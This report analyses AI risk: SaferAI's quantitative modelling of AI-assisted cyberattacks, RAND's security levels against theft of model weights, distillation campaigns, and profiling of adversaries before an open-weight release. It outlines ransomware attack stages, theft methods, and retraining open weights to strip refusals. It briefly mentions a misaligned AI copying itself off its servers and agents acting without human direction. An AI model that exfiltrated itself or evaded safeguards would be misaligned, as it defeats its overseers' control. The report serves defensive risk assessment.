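If an analyst reads the threat term as intent × capability, as the Federation of American Scientists does, any risk without intent becomes zero. The hospital AI agent that might delete a ward's medication records by mistake has no intent to harm, so its risk would be zero however capable it is, however weak the backups are and however many patients would suffer. An agent that could not access the records at all would also have a risk of zero.

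This zero comes from the definition and is not evidence that the agent is safe. The Department of Homeland Security's own definition avoids it. As quoted in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, the *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) allows a threat to be a natural occurrence as well as a person. It measures every threat as a likelihood and, like the NIST guide, considers intent only for attacks. If the agent has a 20% chance of issuing a mistaken deletion this year, half of such deletions get past the backups and the damage is 100 units, the risk is 10, the same as for an attack with those three numbers.

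The Federation of American Scientists still considers accidents a risk. It allows that AI systems might themselves become threat actors, and it uses normal accident theory to explain failures that involve no attacker. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this theory in the 1980s. It holds that people should expect accidents in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so closely linked that a failure spreads faster than operators can contain it. The Federation's analysts see AI pushing more systems toward that condition, in which several small faults can combine into a disaster without negligence or malice.

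Reading threat as likelihood solves the problem for the deleted records, because a deletion is an event with a probability. It helps less with structural harm. If competition leads AI companies to shorten their testing, competition is not a single event to which an analyst can assign a probability. Shorter testing raises the vulnerability term for many attacks and the likelihood of many accidents. An analyst who scores each of those separately may count the effects of competition many times without competition ever appearing on the list.

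## Ranking AI-assisted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method

The risk formula is easiest to use on one narrowly defined kind of attack, because analysts can then look for evidence on each term. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published two papers that take this approach to cyberattacks by people who use AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

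Both papers try to measure uplift, which is how much more an adversary can do with an AI system than without one. AI companies usually test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards once it passes a threshold. The SaferAI researchers object that such tests do not show how much damage the capability would cause, or how much of it the safeguards would prevent.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

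Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers grouped attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists (OC1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They took targets from government lists of critical sectors such as energy, health care and finance, and methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, which matches the product of five attacker levels, the 16 sectors on the US list and seven types of attack.

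Estimating all 560 would have taken years of expert time, so the team cut the list. They favored attacks that had been common, such as ransomware against companies. They removed near-duplicates, implausible combinations such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and attacks for which they expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose the final nine.

| Attacker | Target | Method |
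|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Small companies and regional banks | Deceptive emails, then changed payment details on a real invoice |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Organizations with sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft and blackmail |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and medium companies | Deceptive emails that steal passwords for resale |
| Professional gang of about ten (OC3) | Banks, retailers and telecom companies | Floods of traffic that shut down a service |
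| Professional gang of about ten (OC3) | Small company | Ransomware |
| Professional gang of about ten (OC3) | Large company | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber unit (OC4) | Regional power utility | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber unit (OC4) | Major power utility | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state (OC5) | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios each come in two sizes, so that the researchers could see whether AI helps attackers take on larger victims.

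The team kept only attacks for which they expected noticeable uplift from AI, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence that it does so for cyberattacks in general.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

Murray and colleagues publish their full working for the gang that attacks a small company. The gang has about ten members and $1 million in resources, and it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal business. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang breaks in through an unfixed software flaw, copies the company's data and locks its files, then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

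The researchers first estimated the damage such gangs would do without AI. To count the gangs, they started from LockBit, a ransomware business that had 193 criminal customers, known as affiliates, at its height. They assumed that eight ransomware businesses had about 700 affiliates in total and that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and lock data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

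The researchers estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. They got at most 150 from a gang's staffing, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the need for a steady income. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the researchers' own estimate was 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

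To estimate the chance of success, the team divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do. The gang must get in (60%), run its own software (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), spread through the network (65%) and lock the files (80%). It must also find the valuable data, gather it, send it out and keep remote control throughout, each with an 85% or 90% chance. Each estimate assumes the gang has completed the previous stage. Because failure at any stage ends the attack, the researchers multiplied all nine probabilities to get 6.4%.

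A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom across all successful attacks is $165,000. The total is $815,000, which the researchers round to $0.8 million. The expected damage is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers worked out what the criminals would earn. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. All ten gangs would collect about $21 million, which is plausible given that ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. Victims lose about five times as much as the gangs collect, because most of the damage comes from recovery costs.

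The data behind these estimates are poor, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. With about 3,000 people working as affiliates, that would be roughly 160,000 attempts each, so the figure probably includes every email or automated scan. Sources also disagree about how many victims pay, with some giving 30% and another at least 56%.

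### How AI changes the estimate

No records show how much AI adds to ransomware damage, so the team used scores on two benchmark tests as a substitute. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which someone had offered a reward. The team asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve a particular task and everything easier, then estimate how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack and how likely each stage of an attack would be to succeed.

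The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. This scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

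They also ran the simulated panel on the small-company scenario. The table gives its most likely values.

| | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
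| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $914,000 | $947,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | About $245 million | About $560 million |

In the two AI columns, the last three rows are simple calculations from the panel's most likely values, using the same method as the $102 million. The calculations leave the other four stages unchanged, because the researchers did not ask the panel about stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success. With the AI of October 2025, no stage improves by more than 11 percentage points, but the gains multiply across stages, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises by more than 60%.

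The uncertainty is much larger than the effect. Murray and colleagues combined the panel's ranges in a simulation with 100,000 random draws. With the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a difference of about 200 times.

The human experts expected AI to increase damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two panels gave similar probabilities for the stages of an attack, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. No record of real outcomes exists to show which panel was closer.

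The experts' reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because technical skill is not the main barrier to joining a ransomware business. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected existing gangs to attack more often, because AI could take over their slowest work, finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. A few answers were careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently without looking at that estimate, and another gave the same answer however capable the imagined AI was.

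The team tested one of the experts who reviewed its estimates of risk without AI by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent him. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that an attentive specialist can spot a wrong number about attacks he already knows, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the effect of an AI model that does not exist yet.

### More attacks and better attacks

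AI can increase the number of attempts or make each one more likely to succeed. Without AI, the ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 128 times. Doubling either the attempts or the success rate would produce 256 successes, but doubling the attempts would produce 3,744 failures, compared with 1,744 if the success rate doubled. Every failure is a chance for a company or the police to notice the gang. The remedies also differ, since police can reduce the number of attempts by arresting gang members or seizing their servers, while companies can lower the success rate by fixing flaws sooner.

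Murray and colleagues also separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. AI might draw newcomers into crime without making experienced gangs faster, or the reverse.

In the small-company scenario, the AI of October 2025 raises the success rate by 63% and the total number of attempts by 29%. AI that masters both benchmarks roughly doubles each. Across all nine scenarios, no single factor explains most of the change, though the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest factor. The simulated experts thought that attacking more often would increase the risk of being caught and require more servers and other infrastructure.

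Amateur email fraud shows the largest proportional increase in damage from the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts reasoned that existing models could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. This ranking is by growth, not total damage. The damage from amateur email fraud could triple and still be less than that from one successful attack on a major power utility.

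Damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers who were already skilled. But part of the fall is statistical. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost $20 million, the average is well above $1 million. A simulated expert who keeps the $1 million figure but gives a narrower range lowers the average without saying that AI makes the attack less harmful. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts did this in both scenarios, so the results are weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

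The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but consider them useful for setting priorities. The ranking may be less useful for this than they suggest, because its order comes almost entirely from simulated experts and the problem with narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

The paired scenarios showed no clear sign that AI leads ransomware gangs to move from small companies to large ones. But for power utilities, the number of groups attacking large targets grew relative to the number attacking small ones, especially with AI that masters both benchmarks.

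### Events since the estimates

The October 2025 column is already out of date. It is based on an AI model that solves about half of the Cybench puzzles and an agent that finds about one in eight of the BountyBench flaws. By summer 2026, as United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit thousands of flaws across the major operating systems, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Google's threat analysts had also found what they believe was the first exploit developed with AI for a zero-day flaw, one that the software's maker does not yet know about.

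Some experts in the workshop had argued that AI would not help a gang gain administrator rights unless it could discover zero-day flaws. The reports above show that the strongest models can now do so, so the estimates that relied on this argument are probably too low. For a gang that can get access to such a model, the right-hand column is likely the better guide.

Attackers have also begun to let AI carry out much of an intrusion under human direction. In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Murray and colleagues cite it as a sign that determined attackers can get around a model's safeguards, which is why their estimates assume unrestricted access. The campaign fits poorly with their result that AI slightly hinders elite spies. One case cannot settle whether AI helps such spies, because nobody knows what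 the same people would have achieved without it, but they evidently thought it was worth using.

The link between benchmark scores and real attacks may be weakening too. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, argues that tests of a model alone understate the risk because attackers combine the model with software tools and let it act partly unsupervised. If so, two attackers with the same model could get very different amounts of uplift from it, and a single benchmark score would not show the difference.

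Former officials and security experts interviewed early in the year for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) agreed that a major AI-enabled attack was coming. The possibilities ranged from a targeted strike on utilities to criminals losing control of their own AI agents. SaferAI's power utility scenarios cover the strike, but none of its nine scenarios covers runaway agents. An analyst could rate the criminals' intent and capability accurately and still miss most of the harm from such agents, because the criminals would not have intended it.

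### The balance between attack and defense

The US National Academies asked three specialists to assess how AI is changing the balance between attackers and defenders. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), published in June, concludes that attackers are likely to gain more in the near term. Defenders have to protect every system because an attacker needs only one weakness. AI can also speed up attacks more easily than defense. It can search for flaws and write deceptive messages quickly and in large numbers, but a hospital that installs a software fix still has to check that it does not shut down equipment. Nadya Bliss, one of the three specialists, told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker.

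The SaferAI estimates leave out any new defenses, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The $245 million is therefore what the gangs would cost if companies changed nothing. But small improvements multiply for defenders too, so companies could bring the damage back down to $102 million by cutting the chance of success at each of the five stages in the table by about 16%.

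The experts' comments also suggest that companies could start by dividing their networks into separate parts and keeping backups out of the gang's reach. The simulated panel repeatedly said that AI could do little against a divided network, because the obstacle is how the company has built its systems, not the attacker's lack of skill. They said much the same about the backups. This advice is probably the method's most useful result, and it does not depend on whether the annual damage is $100 million or $1 billion. As with the two hospitals, though, the gang may attack another company instead, so total damage falls only if many companies improve their defenses.

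Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. Anthropic gave selected organizations, including Amazon, access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. According to the World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), 77% of organizations already use AI in their cyber operations, and those that use it extensively cut the average cost of a breach by up to $1.9 million and its length by about 80 days. A saving of $1.9 million is more than twice the total damage in the small-company scenario, so the figure must largely reflect bigger organizations. Organizations that use AI extensively may also have larger security teams, which would lower their losses anyway.

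The National Academies expect restrictions on access to advanced models to help only temporarily, since the technology spreads quickly around the world. In the longer term, they think AI could favor defenders if governments and companies keep investing and coordinate their work. They also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyberattacks, so it will be hard to tell when the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted.

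### Testing the estimates against reality

An analyst who calls a risk "significant" can rarely be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers avoid this problem. If their estimates imply ten times as much damage but real losses stay flat, reviewers know the estimates are wrong and can look for the faulty term. As one test, the researchers predict that once AI models master BountyBench, each gang of about ten people will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

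The test may be less decisive than it sounds. The simulated panel's most likely estimate of attempts per gang rises only from 200 to 250 a year, and cybercrime changes by more than that for other reasons. In one large survey, for example, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025. Criminals, police and companies are all changing their behavior while AI models improve, so even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to AI.

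The method also depends heavily on data about past attacks. If hobbyists have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Analysts would have to guess the new number directly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a completely new type of attack would need a different method.

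Like the Homeland Security formula, the calculation treats its terms as independent. The researchers say they would expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers, but their calculation does not include this effect. Where the effect is strong, the estimate for highly capable AI is too low.

The method paper mentions that an AI agent could itself be the attacker, but leaves this possibility off the list as probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within that period, the AI company Hugging Face suffered an intrusion that no person directed. One incident does not show that such attacks cause much of the total damage, but the list, drawn mainly from past attacks, did not include them.

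Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, because such an event would have an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. Analysts would have to estimate the whole risk, not just the increase, because there would be no figure for the risk without AI. The researchers do not claim that the method works for slower harms with no clear sequence of events, such as disruption of the labor market.

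## Ranking the attackers who might steal a model

Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals could use AI without restrictions, and stealing a model's weights is one way to do that. When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious behavior, close accounts or withdraw the model. A thief who copies the weights once can avoid these safeguards by running the model on other computers. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and pass it on, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

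Theft is also much cheaper than building a similar model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

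Most current work on protecting models starts from that report. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists the ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and describes five levels of security to stop them.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

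RAND sorts attacks into classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, skills, time, money and existing access behind them. Murray and colleagues used the same classes in their cyberattack scenarios.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Security level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | One person with limited training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Login with more than a password, regular software updates |
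| Lone professional (OC2) | One capable specialist, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| Criminal gang or insider (OC3) | Ten experienced specialists, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 | A program to detect disloyal employees, two independent layers of defense |
| Standard state operation (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
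| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The strongest states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. The specialists in a top-priority operation have skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

Each security level is defined by the attacker it should stop. A company reaches SL3 if it can probably stop a criminal gang or an insider, and RAND's list of measures is a guide to what that usually takes. The highest level requires less confidence, since a company need only be able to claim plausibly that it would stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND considered even that impossible with existing technology.

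Ranking attackers on a single scale hides some differences between them. An employee with a grudge has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but may already have access to the weights. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

### One laboratory, two attackers

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized software, stealing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are exploiting flaws specific to AI systems, eavesdropping or gaining access to isolated networks, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing employees. Strong protection in one category does not make up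 for a gap in another.

Experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. They used a five-point scale, with each point covering 20 percentage points. The table shows their scores for a laboratory with the basic security of an average technology company.

| Method | Criminal gang (OC3) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|
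| Tricking employees | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 60–80% |

Of the 38 methods, the gang has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with 13, the state with 29, and amateurs with none. If the laboratory is worried only about the gang, it should train its employees to recognize deception and watch for bribery, and it can give less attention to spies among its job applicants. If it is worried about the state, screening applicants is as urgent as training employees and watching for bribery.

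RAND uses these scores to assign each defense to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1, the bottom of the scale, for the method the defense blocks. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for a gang but 3 for a standard state operation, so defenses against it first become necessary at SL4. By this test, nine of the 38 methods require defenses only against states, though the figure in RAND's text is eight.

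The rule may be too lenient, because a score of 1 can still mean a chance of up to 20%. If ten gangs tried independently, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. An operation also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing attackers than for predicting how often thefts will happen.

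The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

### Why the scale leaves out most of intent

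The five classes are defined mainly by what attackers can do rather than what they want. This makes sense if the purpose is to work out the cost of protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on protecting research methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what security an organization would need to protect something from an attacker with a given capability. The organization has to decide for itself which attackers to worry about.

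Putting capability ahead of intent also makes practical sense. A government can decide in a day to steal a model, and the target may never learn of the decision. A government's hacking units take years to build, and so do the secure buildings and specialized hardware that might keep them out. A company that waited for evidence of intent would probably start building its defenses too late.

Intent still affects the results. RAND's scores take into account whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of a method, which is partly why an armed break-in scores so low for a gang. The top class also depends on priorities, because even the strongest states attempt only a handful of operations in that class. A laboratory needs SL5 only if a state might choose it as one of those few targets.

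*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests which laboratories those might be. Its main example is a company close to automating AI research completely. Such a company's best model might be worth more for inventing its successors than for serving customers, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal it or stop the company from using it. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about rival states' intent, and the case for the most expensive level of security depends on it.

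### How well developers protect their weights

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies and government specialists. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in sealed areas of a network with no outside connection, and physically limit how fast data can leave. If the weights filled two terabytes and data could leave at one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, giving guards time to notice.

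Such protection would make research slower and more expensive. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

Current practice is well below this. In a talk called *Security*, a member of the task force said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. That falls short of SL2, which requires companies to keep weights only on servers.

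The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires models that reach certain capability thresholds to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the 2026 version keeps this standard for the company's models, adds protection against insiders, and recommends SL4 for the industry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should try to meet whatever standard it recommends for everyone.

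According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the older policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of such a commitment. A company can therefore know which attackers could steal its model and still decide that stopping them would put it too far behind its competitors.

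Public evidence of theft is limited. RAND counted one clear case by early 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Also in 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts.

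These cases are weak evidence of how often states steal weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of public cases could mean that the attacks are rare or that they succeed, so analysts have to rely heavily on estimates of what states are capable of.

Trade secrets may be a better target than weights for some thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve several generations of models. An employee can also pass on a method in conversation, which is impossible with terabytes of weights. But a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal gang would probably prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method.

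### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The copier sends the model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it secretly and against the developer's terms.

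In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic said three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account might not have stopped them.

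On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the US agency for electronic intelligence, issued a joint warning with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies said Moonshot AI had copied from 18 US models, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model on sale. They believe Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

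The accusations come from the companies' competitors and from a rival government. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing values intellectual property. The volume of questions also does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying rather than from its developers' own work.

RAND included distillation among its 38 methods, but in 2024 its experts gave a top-priority state operation only a 40–60% chance of success and a criminal gang 20–40%. RAND warned that these scores could change very quickly. If the US agencies are right, companies were copying useful abilities on a large scale later that year, so the scores were probably too low for partial copying.

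The case also fits poorly into the five classes. An AI company that distills a competitor's model needs money for queries and engineers who can train models, but not spies or physical access. Storing the weights more securely will not stop the company, because it uses the same access as a paying customer. The developer has to verify its customers, look for coordinated accounts and share warnings with other companies. Distillation usually gives the copier less than theft would, because it captures only what appears in the model's answers.

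### If open models are only months behind

Skeptics can argue that weight theft matters less than RAND's approach suggests, because attackers have little reason to spend $1 billion stealing a model that might soon have a free equivalent. Open-weight models trail the best private ones by only months, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers see China's open models closing the gap with the United States.

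The objection is largely right about older models. RAND excludes models whose weights are already public, because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Even a secret model loses its lead as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power.

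It is much weaker for the newest models. Their most dangerous abilities may not yet exist in any open model, and a few months can be enough for defenders to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos, which they could use to find and fix flaws in their own software. A thief who stole the weights during that period could have attacked the same flaws before the fixes were ready.

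A short lead could also matter more if models start to improve AI research. A state that stole such a model might use those months to build a better one, and the gap might not close as it has in the past. Thiergart and colleagues have this situation in mind, although nobody knows how much a stolen model would help without its developer's staff and data centers.

So the priority given to theft should depend on how far a model is ahead of the best one that anyone can download. A company could spend heavily to protect its newest model, then relax that protection as open models catch up. The ranking would then need regular updates, particularly if distillation helps open models catch up faster.

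### Protection that works without an attacker

Some defenses against theft also reduce risks that don't involve a thief. A limit on how fast data can leave a building slows a spy, an engineer who uploads the wrong file, and an AI system that tries to copy itself to another computer. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and say the defenses against it overlap substantially with those against states. Their draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models.

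Secure storage doesn't prevent harms from a model that its owner lawfully holds and uses. If a hospital uses a model that recommends the wrong dose, guarding the weights doesn't protect the patient. It also doesn't stop a company from using its own model to gain power over its competitors or customers, or ease the pressure on rival states to deploy AI before testing it. Strong security might even concentrate power further by keeping the most capable models in fewer hands.

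## Judging who could misuse an openly released model

Some developers publish their model's weights. Anyone can then study and adapt the model, and no single company decides who may use it. But the developer gives up the same controls it would lose if the weights were stolen, and it can't undo the release.

The developer therefore has to judge before release who might misuse the model, including people who have not yet thought of doing so. Records of past crimes, which support the estimates for ransomware, help little with attacks that nobody has tried. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing possible adversaries by their skills and resources instead. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

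### Six attributes of an adversary

An analyst using Zhang's method gives an adversary a tier for each of six attributes. The table shows the lowest and highest tiers.

| Attribute | What it describes | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI models | Types requests into an existing service | Makes breakthroughs that others thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
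| Organizational capacity | Structure of the group | One to four people who do everything | A lasting institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to spend | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time spent on the attack, including preparation | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

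Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 profiles. Unlike RAND's single scale, separate tiers can describe an adversary who is strong in one respect and weak in another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone. The researcher has expertise, several months and access to a university laboratory, but little money or experience with AI. A model would teach the researcher little biology but might help with planning. Zhang suggests that a test for this case should measure help with planning and use trained scientists as volunteers rather than second-year students.

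The budget tiers come from what attackers have spent. Of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on the program behind its 1995 sarin attack. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker because the terrorism figures measure planning before an attack, while the hacking figures measure how long intruders went unnoticed in a network.

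Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification, but did not test whether two analysts would give the same adversary the same tiers.

### How developers describe attackers

By April 2026, 12 leading developers had published policies on severe AI risks, and Zhang collected every description of an attacker in them. Magic, which builds AI for programming, gave one of the most specific descriptions. It imagined someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. Other developers used labels such as "well-resourced" without saying how much money or how many people they meant. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of misuse.

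Most of the developers that describe likely attackers in detail keep their weights private. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish theirs, have said little about which attackers they worry about. They may have worked this out internally, but outsiders can't check whether their tests used realistic adversaries.

Vague descriptions also make test results hard to compare. Two companies could each report that their model gives "low-skilled" attackers no significant help, even if one tested first-year students for an afternoon and the other tested laboratory technicians for two months. Zhang wants developers to commit to a full profile before they run a test, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results.

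### One test result, two adversaries

The two profiles below use Zhang's tiers. They are illustrations, not descriptions of real people or programs.

| Attribute | Lone novice | Moderately funded state program |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into a chatbot | Can retrain a model's weights |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Works and solves problems independently |
| Organizational capacity | One person | 30 to 100 people under central command |
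| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Its own laboratories and computers |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | One to six months | More than six months |

Even a moderately funded state program probably belongs in the top budget tier, so the scale can't distinguish it from the richest states.

Suppose a model does as well as specialists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. A novice gets advice far beyond what he could work out alone, but he has no laboratory to use it in and often can't tell when the model is wrong. Scientists working for a state already know much of what the model tells them, but they can spot its errors and try its good suggestions immediately, so the model may speed up their work more than his.

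Suppose the same model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. In an ordinary chat service, that would stop most of the novice's attempts. Once the weights are public, however, the state's engineers could retrain the model until it no longer refused. Any skilled hobbyist could do the same and post the altered copy for the novice to download. A refusal rate is therefore little help in judging what either adversary could do with an openly released model, and a developer planning such a release should test the model with its safeguards removed.

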